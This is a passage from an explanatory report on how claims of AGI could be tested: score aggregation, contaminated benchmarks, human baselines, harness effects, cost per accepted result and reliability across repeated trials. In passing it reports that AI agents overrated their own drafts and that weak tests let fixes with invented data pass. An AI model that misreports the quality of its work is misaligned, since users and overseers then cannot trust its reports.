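Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, and the definition requires a result of at least 80.

| Rule | Result | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the scores, divide by ten) | 82 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores, take the tenth root) | 72 | No |
| Harmonic mean (divide ten by the sum of 1/score) | 50 | No |
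| Minimum | 10 | No |
| Share of domains with a score of at least 50 | 90% | Yes |

The last rule depends heavily on its threshold. With a threshold of 91 instead of 50, no domain would pass. The minimum depends on how the tester divides tasks into domains. If the tester merged the weak domain with one of the strong ones, the merged domain would average 50. The minimum would rise from 10 to 50, and every domain would pass the threshold of 50, although the system would be the same.

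The choice of mean greatly changes GPT-5's overall score. From the same ten domain scores, Fourati gets 58% with the arithmetic mean, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handled GPT-5's zero for storing memories. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. The choice of mean also matters within each domain, because a domain score combines smaller tests. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning becomes 19% with a weighted geometric mean and 5% with an unweighted one.

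A strength can fairly make up for a weakness when people can use the system only for what it does well. A company could give the invented system the nine kinds of work it does well and keep the tenth for its staff. An arithmetic mean weighted by hours is about right for measuring how much of the work the system could take over.

Averaging lets high scores offset low ones, which is a bad rule when every job needs all the abilities together. Suppose each score is a chance of success, and each project has one step from each domain. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the system will finish only about 4% of its projects, despite its average of 82. Offsetting is also wrong where one kind of failure is dangerous, which is why a driving examiner fails a candidate who runs a red light, however well they park. If the definition covers "virtually all cognitive tasks", a rule that lets a system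 skip a whole domain contradicts it.

For most definitions of AGI, a sensible compromise is to require both a high average and a lower minimum for each domain, say 80 overall and at least 50 in every domain. The invented system would fail, for a clear reason. The minimum has to be well below the average because the lowest of ten scores is partly due to bad luck. If a system can do exactly 80% of the tasks in each of ten domains, and is tested on 30 tasks per domain, its lowest score will be about 68% on average.

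### Contaminated tests

No rule for combining scores can make up for a badly chosen task set. A benchmark is contaminated if a model has seen the questions or answers in training. The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which for a time was the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model reads a bug report and writes a fix, and automated tests hidden from the model check whether the fix works.

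In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using this version of the benchmark, which it had created. To find out why progress had slowed, its staff examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these were so flawed that even a very capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned.

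Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a detail that the bug report didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the detail from the project's later release notes. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

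The flawed problems OpenAI identified make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would have had trouble scoring much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Further gains would have been better evidence of memorization than of programming skill. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, but they can compare a model's scores on public test items with its scores on private or new ones. Much lower scores on the private or new items suggest contamination, provided those items are no harder.

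### Tasks chosen because a computer can grade them

Benchmarks tend to favor tasks that are easy to grade automatically. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks for AI agents were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management is 88% digital, but it made up only 1.4% of the test tasks, while legal work is 70% digital and made up 0.3%. They attribute the imbalance to programming tasks being easy to write down and check. Comparing a benchmark's mix of tasks with the population of tasks it is supposed to represent reveals this problem.

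A second sign is a gap between the automatic grade and the opinion of someone who would have to use the work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four people who maintain software in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting 32% of the original human fixes. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with human reviewers than with the automatic tests, so a 60% test score didn't mean that 60% of the fixes were ready to use. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the gap doesn't show what they could have done with feedback.

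Some benchmark tests barely check whether the work is correct. Hua and colleagues examined 25 tasks from the programming benchmark APEX-SWE. One task was to upload a file of user records. Six tests checked that the program ran and put a non-empty file in the right place, but none compared the records with the originals. In 13 of the 25 tasks, a result with wrong data, such as invented records, could have passed every test.

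When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so the errors pushed scores in both directions.

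### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Test designers often discard questions that models can already answer, as Epoch did with its chart-making task. The score then no longer measures the share of all tasks a model can do. Suppose a model completes 950 of 1,000 office tasks, and the designers keep only the 50 it failed. Its score is now 0%. If 20 of those failures were chance errors on tasks it can usually do, it will score about 40% on its next attempt without having improved.

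*Humanity's First Exam* has this bias by design. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they warn that the result is not a sample of everyday questions. The leading models' success rate on ordinary easy questions is therefore probably higher than 96% to 98%. The filtering also removed every question in three categories, including calculations with dates, and left visual and spatial questions as 57% of the total. APEX-Agents may have a similar bias, since its designers used language models to help make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much this had made the tasks differ from real work.

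Selecting questions that models fail also collects bad questions, because a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. After removing the questions that people had found too hard, Kelly and colleagues audited the remaining 251 sets and discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording or incorrect reference answers. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found so many flaws partly because it examined problems that a model kept failing.

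One warning sign is that the models used for filtering do much worse than others of similar ability. Another is a sudden jump in scores with the next generation of models, although real progress can also cause this. The safest way to choose tasks for a definition of AGI is to draw them before anyone has tried them on a model, then remove only those with a fault that a reviewer can identify without knowing which models passed.

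## Setting depth: which humans the system is compared with

A task set determines what a system has to do, but not how well. Most definitions of AGI set that standard by comparing the system with people. "Human level" is too vague to test unless the definition names the group of people, the percentile the system has to reach among them, and the conditions under which they take the test.

The choice of comparison group alone can change whether a system counts as human-level. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gathers human scores on many AI benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, skilled generalists scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, and experts in the subject scored 81%. A model that scored 60% would be far above human level compared with the generalists, but well below it compared with the experts. The best model beat both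 groups with 94.6%. The term "expert" also needs explaining. On a chemistry test in the same collection, people with doctorates in the field scored only 43%, probably because the questions covered the whole subject and a chemist knows one part of it well.

*The Relativity of AGI* concludes that human-level intelligence is a "sociological comparison" and can't be the basis of a theoretical definition. That may be right, but a tester can still compare a system with a named group of humans.

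### Choosing the group

| Group | Used in | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who have the skill | Levels of AGI | Deciding who counts as skilled |
| A well-educated adult | The ten-domain score | Describes an ideal person, not a sample |
| Representative adults with upper secondary education | Google DeepMind's cognitive profile | Most have never tried specialized tasks |
| Paid professionals | GDPval, Remote Labor Index | Results depend on which professionals take part |
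| The best experts | Stricter definitions of AGI | Few exist, and testing them is expensive |

A representative sample works well for things nearly everyone does, such as following a conversation, but badly for specialized skills. Most adults have never written a computer program, so a system that could write only the simplest one would beat most of them at programming. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* argues for using experts instead, because beating most humans at coding or chess is "not really well-defined."

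Comparing the system only with people who have the skill avoids this problem, but the percentile depends on who is included. A system might translate better than 60% of people who speak both French and English, but only 10% of professional translators. Professionals are the right group for a claim about jobs, while the representative sample is better for a claim about ordinary mental abilities because it includes people who are bad at the task.

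The strictest definitions compare the system with the best experts. One term from the forecasting literature, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", means a system that at least matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets "full" AGI at a similar level and points out that no human has this kind of intelligence. If becoming an expert in an occupation takes ten years, a person could master only four of the 44 occupations in GDPval during a forty-year career. Only a large group of experts could meet the standard.

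*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and reserves "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. What one source calls AGI is therefore close to what the other calls superintelligence, and forecasts based on the two definitions could differ by years. Aguilera Briones warns that if the comparison group is defined only as "human", a claimant can quietly choose whichever group makes the system look best. The definition should name the group before anyone sees the results.

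### Beating the median on everything

Few people are above the median on all ten abilities in a cognitive profile, even though people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Fewer still are above a higher percentile on all ten. The figures in this table are calculated assuming that each ability follows a bell curve and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation.

| Required on all ten abilities | Unrelated abilities | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
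|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 50th percentile | 1 person in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 620 | 1 in 10 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

If each pair of the ten abilities had a correlation of 0.5, a sample of 1,000 people would probably include nobody at or above the 99th percentile on all ten. A system with that profile would be far more unusual than "99th percentile" suggests.

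With the same correlation, half of all people have at least one ability below about the 14th percentile. A definition that requires only the abilities of a typical person could therefore require the system's average across the ten abilities to be at least as high as the median person's average, and its weakest ability to be at least as good as the median person's weakest. Somewhat fewer than half of all people would meet both requirements, compared with 1 in 11 for the stricter rule. This also gives a less arbitrary way to set the minimum for each domain.

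The stricter rule is still defensible, because customers will give a general AI system every kind of task, including the ones it is worst at, whereas people can choose work that suits them. Someone who is bad at picturing shapes, for example, can avoid becoming an architect. But a definition that uses the stricter rule shouldn't describe the result as matching an average person.

### How the ARC-AGI-3 baseline moved

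The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, changed within weeks of the benchmark's launch in March 2026. Each level's baseline was originally the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time players. The ARC Prize Foundation excluded the best player as a possible outlier but, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, still wanted a strong standard.

In April the ARC Prize Foundation switched to the median player, giving luck as one reason. On at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest route before a player could know it, and under the earlier, tighter baseline, one such choice could ruin a score. In September, the foundation described the new baseline more precisely as the median among players who *completed* the level.

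Leaving out the players who failed makes the human baseline harder to match. Suppose ten people try a level. Six finish it, in 20, 24, 30, 36, 45 and 60 actions, and four give up. ARC Prize uses the middle player's number of actions as the baseline, or the slower player's when there are two in the middle. If an AI finishes in 45 actions, ARC Prize divides the baseline by 45 and squares the result to get the AI's score, up to a limit of 115%.

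| Baseline | Actions | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best player | 24 | 28% |
| Median of the six who finished | 36 | 64% |
| Median of all ten, ranking those who gave up last | 60 | 115% |

The AI played the same game each time. It was slower than four of the six people who finished, but it did at least as well as six of the ten who tried.

In ARC Prize's results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). In 15 of the games, most players did not finish.

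The comparison group also shrinks as a game goes on. Of the twelve people who played the game sp80, at least ten completed the first level, five completed the fourth, and two completed the sixth and last. Later levels count most toward the score, so the AI's result depends most on a comparison with the few strongest players. When only two or three people finish a level, the median rule uses the second-best player's result, as the old rule did. The April change therefore did not change the baseline for the last level in five of the public games.

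The foundation can reasonably defend leaving out people who gave up, since they have no final action count to compare. A baseline taken from those who finished is a fair measure of how efficiently people play once they understand a game, but not of how well people do in general. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. momom2, who criticized the scoring, very roughly estimated from the published graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

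The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar problem. Its leaderboard listed a "human panel" at 100% because two or more people had solved each task, at least in part. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that the average participant solved 53% or less of the tasks used to score AI. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, below the listed human score but well above the average participant's.

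The human baseline came from people who did better than many of the other players, so the scores below 1% in March exaggerated the gap between AI and ordinary people. The high baseline also makes it more impressive that GPT-6 Astra later used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

### Making the human test fair

A human baseline is itself an experiment, and researchers often report it badly. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite work by Wei and colleagues from the same year on one common fault, claiming that a model is "above human average" without clearly defining how expert the humans were. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe who the people were, how the testers recruited them and got them to perform, how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI's. A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.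 They wrote these rules for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but the rules would suit a claim of AGI just as well.

The conditions under which people are tested can change whether an AI system beats them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about pictures. They got 67% right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterward, and 81% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people in the first condition, but only six beat those in the second.

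Readers usually can't check for this problem. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested, and only one report mentioned a time limit.

Equal conditions also have to let people show what they can do. On V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, people in this study got at most 61% right, although the published human score was 99%. Participants saw the images at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such images or labeling the human score as limited by the display.

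Pay affects how hard people try. The ARC-AGI-3 players got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. A player who wanted to earn the most would abandon a hard game quickly and look for an easy one. A few players did this so often that the foundation excluded their sessions. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20, so others may have done the same less obviously. Some who failed could probably have finished with more patience. Testers can reduce this problem by giving everyone a fixed set of tasks and paying for accuracy on all of them. They should also decide in advance which sessions to exclude, because dropping weak players afterward raises the baseline.

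Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the same conditions, but this is hard to do. The human players of ARC-AGI-3 had no scratch pad, while the standard harness lets a model carry notes from one turn to the next. People can remember the previous move without notes, so taking the model's notes away might be less fair than letting it keep them. When testers can't make the conditions equal, they should report the difference. They also need to specify whether people may use AI, because otherwise the human baseline may partly measure the chatbots that some participants consulted.

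The number of people needed depends on the percentile. If a system beats five of ten randomly chosen people, its true percentile could be from about the 19th to the 81st (a 95% confidence interval). Ten people are enough to show that a game is playable, but too few to estimate the median precisely. If a system beats 99 of 100 people, its true percentile could be as low as the 95th. If it beats 990 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 98.2 to 99.5.

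Requiring a system to beat everyone in the sample is a poor standard, because it gets harder to meet as the sample grows. The best of 10,000 people will usually be much better than the best of 100. For very high standards, recruiting known experts makes more sense than hoping that a random sample includes some.

A definition based on general mental abilities could set the required depth like this:

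> On each of the ten abilities, the system scores above the median score of at least 1,000 randomly chosen adults who have finished upper secondary school. The people and the system get the same tasks, instructions, tools and time limits. The results include people who give up, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the system's percentile lies above 50.

To pass in a comparison with 1,000 people, a system would have to beat just over 53% of them on every ability. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling people. The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty, which testers would have to estimate separately.

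## Fixing the tools and the costs

An announcement that GPT-6 Astra is AGI names a model, but testers and customers always use a larger system, which consists of the model and a harness. The model is a trained neural network that receives text or images and produces a reply. The harness is the software that controls what input the model receives, what it can look up later and what happens to its replies. The harness may save notes between sessions, run code that the model has written, or send a draft to a second AI agent for criticism. Each of these additions can do part of a task. For example, if the task is to multiply two twenty-digit numbers and the harness can run code, a short program can do the multiplication, and the model only has to write the program when one is needed.

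Anyone making a claim therefore has to state whether it concerns a model with minimal software or one with particular tools, and list the tools. Otherwise, a customer who buys access to the model alone may get much worse results than advertised.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's tests of Astra in September 2026 show how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize ran the same model on the same unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games and changed only the harness and the amount of reasoning.

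The standard harness passes the model's written reply to its next turn, but not its hidden reasoning. If the model works something out but doesn't include it in the reply, it has to work it out again. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. It keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long, a process called compaction.

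ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning settings (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
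| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two best-known numbers, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best of six runs with each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run instead of an average, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could be luck.

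The Provider Adapter performed better and cost less at every setting. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for) with the Provider Adapter. Runs with less reasoning tended to cost more, perhaps because a model that thinks less before each move needs more moves.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its own developer designed for it. It now publishes both results with labels, but it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

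The choice of harness can change which model comes first. Faisal reports that with the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%.

### The dispute over which score counts

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the harness instead. Her best evidence is in the bottom row of the table, where Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. She also objects to a popular comparison, which her own publication had printed, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from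 the standard harness.

She is right about the comparison, but Astra also outscored Sol when both used the standard harness, by 62.7% to 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. If that tripling applied to the official 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%. The same two features raised Astra's score almost to the maximum, so the harness can't explain the whole result.

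OpenAI had been puzzled by Sol's low score, because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. In one of the ARC games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. On this view, the standard harness mostly measures how well a model copes with losing its reasoning, which it would keep in normal use.

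Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind give more general reasons for testing the whole system. Companies often don't disclose how their products work, and the parts may be hard to separate, so outsiders can't easily isolate "the model". ARC Prize has this problem too. It gives models no tools, but it can't see whether a company's servers use any before replying. Burnell and colleagues also argue that a test without the usual tools is weak evidence of how a system will perform with them.

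A harness can contain the solution to a benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an extreme case that ARC Prize built as a demonstration, a harness that replays human players' moves and scores 100% on the public games. ARC Prize originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the AI's intelligence, not that of the engineers who had prepared it for the games. According to the website Noqta, Chollet now rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings that every customer can use. Keeping the model's reasoning is a general setting, since it adds no information about the games.

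The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique for GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. ARC Prize expects the best harness ideas to keep moving into models. A definition that requires "the model alone" to pass could therefore allow a technique in 2028 that it ruled out in 2026.

The whole system's score is the better evidence of what an AI product can do, if the harness contains nothing made for the test and customers can get the same setup. The 99.9% is then the score of Astra with retained reasoning and compaction. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

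Some tools defeat the purpose of a test. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that searches the web during a test of its memory for historical events. The test then measures only how well the system searches. ARC Prize likewise warns that when Astra was tested with the ability to write and run code, its results showed the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### The cost of one accepted result

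A definition based on paid work needs a limit on cost, because an employer won't use a system that costs fifty times as much as a person. A definition based on abilities or learning needs one too, because someone with a big enough budget could run a system a thousand times and present the only good answer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* goes further and treats efficiency as part of intelligence, so it plots each score against its cost.

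The price of a single run is misleading, because some runs fail and somebody has to find out which. A better measure is:

> cost per accepted result = (running cost + checking cost) ÷ share of attempts accepted

The running cost covers everything in the harness, including any helper agents. The checking cost is mostly the time a person spends deciding whether the work is good enough. Dividing by the share of attempts accepted adds the cost of failed attempts. If one attempt in four is accepted, each accepted result costs as much as four attempts.

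Suppose a company needs a sales report. An analyst earning $40 an hour takes two hours to write it, and a colleague on the same pay checks it in 15 minutes. An AI system can produce a report for $3. These numbers are invented.

| | Running cost or wages | Checking | Share accepted | Cost per accepted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | $80 | $10 | 90% | $100 |
| AI | $3 | $10 | 50% | $26 |
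| AI that costs nothing to run | $0 | $10 | 50% | $20 |
| AI whose reports take an hour to check | $3 | $40 | 50% | $86 |
| AI that rarely succeeds | $3 | $10 | 10% | $130 |

Per accepted report, the AI is about four times cheaper than the analyst, though comparing only $3 with $80 would make it look 27 times cheaper. If checking takes an hour, most of the saving disappears, and if only one report in ten is good enough, the AI costs more than the analyst.

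The formula is correct only if a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last one. That may be wrong, because an AI that misunderstands a report once may misunderstand it every time. The company could instead give the work to the analyst after one failure. The average cost would then be $3 + $10 + half of $100, or $63. With either method, the AI saves money only if the company accepts more than 13% of its reports, because one attempt costs $13 and an accepted report from the analyst costs $100.

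The formula also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If one accepted report in fifty contains a hidden mistake that costs $1,000 to fix, that adds an average of $20 to the cost of each accepted report. Hidden mistakes in the analyst's reports add to the analyst's cost in the same way.

### What ARC's human testers cost

ARC Prize compares Astra's cost with the pay of the people who tested the games. They earned $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or about $12.78 per game, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished.

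Astra's costs cover all 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for official scores, so the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game and the 62.7% run about $475. Per game attempted, the 99.9% run cost about 27 times a person's pay before bonuses.

But people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games. If they did equally well on the private ones, each finished game cost about $35 ($12.78 divided by 0.42, plus the $5 bonus). Astra finished nearly every game in its 99.9% run, so it cost about ten times as much as people per finished game. Checking cost nothing, because the game registers a win. The same calculation doesn't work for the other run, because its 62.7% score measures efficiency, not the share of games finished.

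The fee is also generous for playing games, at about $77 an hour, because it had to be high enough to attract members of the public to a test center in San Francisco. Astra would look even more expensive if its cost were compared with ordinary wages.

ARC Prize also offers a comparison based on the energy a human brain uses, but wages are the better standard for a definition, since nobody can hire a person for the price of that energy. At household electricity prices, the energy costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, which would make Astra about 500,000 times as expensive. The comparison is unfair because Astra's price also covers chips, buildings and staff.

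### Test budgets

A score also depends on how much the testers spend. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in the table cost more, for a total of nearly $360,000 at retail prices. If the limit had been enforced, the runs might have stopped before Astra finished the games.

The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, gave different models different budgets. For its July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project by default but $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more per token and would have hit the $50 limit on most projects. The higher budget was a reasonable way to find out what Fable 5 could do, but the results don't show which model would do the most for a client who had only $50.

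The testers also found that the agent that criticized drafts improved the results and made extra money more useful, because the first agent tended to overrate its own work. Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8% is therefore the rate for a system with a critic and a budget of up to $150.

If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, not counting the cost of checking the work. For Claude Opus 4.8, which had a budget of $50 per project and an automation rate of 8.3%, the figure would have been about $600. The actual costs were lower because many projects finished under budget, but the model with the higher automation rate was not necessarily cheaper per accepted project. The freelancers had charged about $600 on average.

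A larger budget doesn't guarantee a better result either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores that developers report for their own systems on the 25 public games. One coding agent scored 99.0% for $400, or $16 per game, while an adapted general-purpose agent scored 5.2% for $2,912. Developers can study the public games in advance, so these scores are weak evidence of general ability, but they show how much a system's design can affect its costs.

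### Why a cost condition needs a date

A system that is too expensive today may be affordable next year without getting any better. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

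Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on math problems. They fell fastest just after AI first reached a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Erol and colleagues, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found an even wider range, with costs falling 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

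If the cost of playing ARC's games fell 7- to 10-fold a year, it would take 12 to 14 months for a system as good as Astra to cost no more than the human testers. It would take about six months at the fastest rate that Roodman and Bye found, and about a year and a half at the slowest.

The cost of accepted work will probably fall more slowly, because people still have to check it. If the running cost of the AI-written sales report fell 13-fold, from $3 to 23 cents, the cost per accepted report would drop from $26 to only about $20. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Mira similarly predicted a much flatter curve once retries and human approval are included.

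A condition such as "costs no more than a person" needs a date for both the AI's price and the person's wage. A definition could require that the cost per accepted result, at retail prices on January 1, 2027, be no higher than what a competent person charged for the same work on that day. If a system exceeded that limit in January but met it in June because its price had fallen, a claim that it was AGI in January would still be false.

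## Testing robustness: repeated trials and changed conditions

The cost per accepted result applies only when somebody checks the work and throws out the failures. If nobody checks, a customer needs to know how often the system fails and whether anyone can predict when. An average score gives only the failure rate, so testers also have to repeat tasks and change the conditions.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

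Suppose a system succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and one attempt has no influence on the next. Over *k* attempts:

> chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k
>
> chance of succeeding every time = p^k

Researchers use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k succeed. If a system succeeds on 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of ten successes in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

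| Success per attempt | At least once in ten | All ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 11% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 60% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

At-least-once success is the right measure when a quick, dependable check can pick out the good attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker can tolerate nine bad proofs, because the checker will reject them. A company that lets the system pay invoices unsupervised needs it to be right every time. A large gap between the at-least-once and every-time scores means the system can find solutions it doesn't find consistently. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that a high at-least-once score doesn't predict how well the system would do after further training.

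### Why real errors are not independent

The formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but some tasks are harder for a system than others. A system that always gets 95 of 100 tasks right and always gets the other five wrong averages 95%. If someone picks one task at random and runs it ten times, the chance that all ten attempts succeed is also 95%, not the 60% that the formula predicts. Retrying doesn't help, because the chance of at least one success is also 95%. If someone instead gives the system ten different tasks from the list, the chance that it gets them all right is 58%, close to the formula's prediction.

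Real systems fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. The agent talked to a simulated customer, whose wording varied slightly between runs, and automatic checks compared the final records with the correct ones.

| Model | Average success | Tasks it always got right | Sometimes | Never |
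|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Opus 5 got 241 tasks right all 20 times and never succeeded on 106. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would probably not have got any right all 20 times, and it should have succeeded at least once on practically every task.

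Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average but would suit different customers. A company that can find out in advance which tasks Astra fails can give those to people and trust Astra with many of the rest. Kimi K3 is more useful to someone who can check each result and try again. The average alone doesn't show this difference, so a report should also state how many tasks the system always, sometimes and never completes, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends.

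### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues' test of easy one-minute questions, combines repetition with rewording. Its 544 questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. In one group, the original shows a sentence in colored letters and asks for the color of the second letter of every word. A variant shows a neon sign and asks about the third letter. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

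The main score is the chance that a model gets 16 answers right, four for each of four versions of a question. Kelly and colleagues estimate it from six tries at each version by counting the possible sets of four tries that contain no mistake. If a model gets one version right five times out of six, only 5 of the 15 possible sets for that version are free of mistakes. One mistake in all 24 tries therefore cuts the score for the whole group of versions to 33%.

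The last column of this table shows what the formula would predict if errors were independent.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

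The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 7 points to 29. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Without them, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67%.

About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one group of questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers to that version and 11 to the other three combined. Using one company's model to check another's therefore gives less protection against errors than it seems to.

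Visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning, its score for answering correctly all 16 times rose from 55% to 98% on math and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

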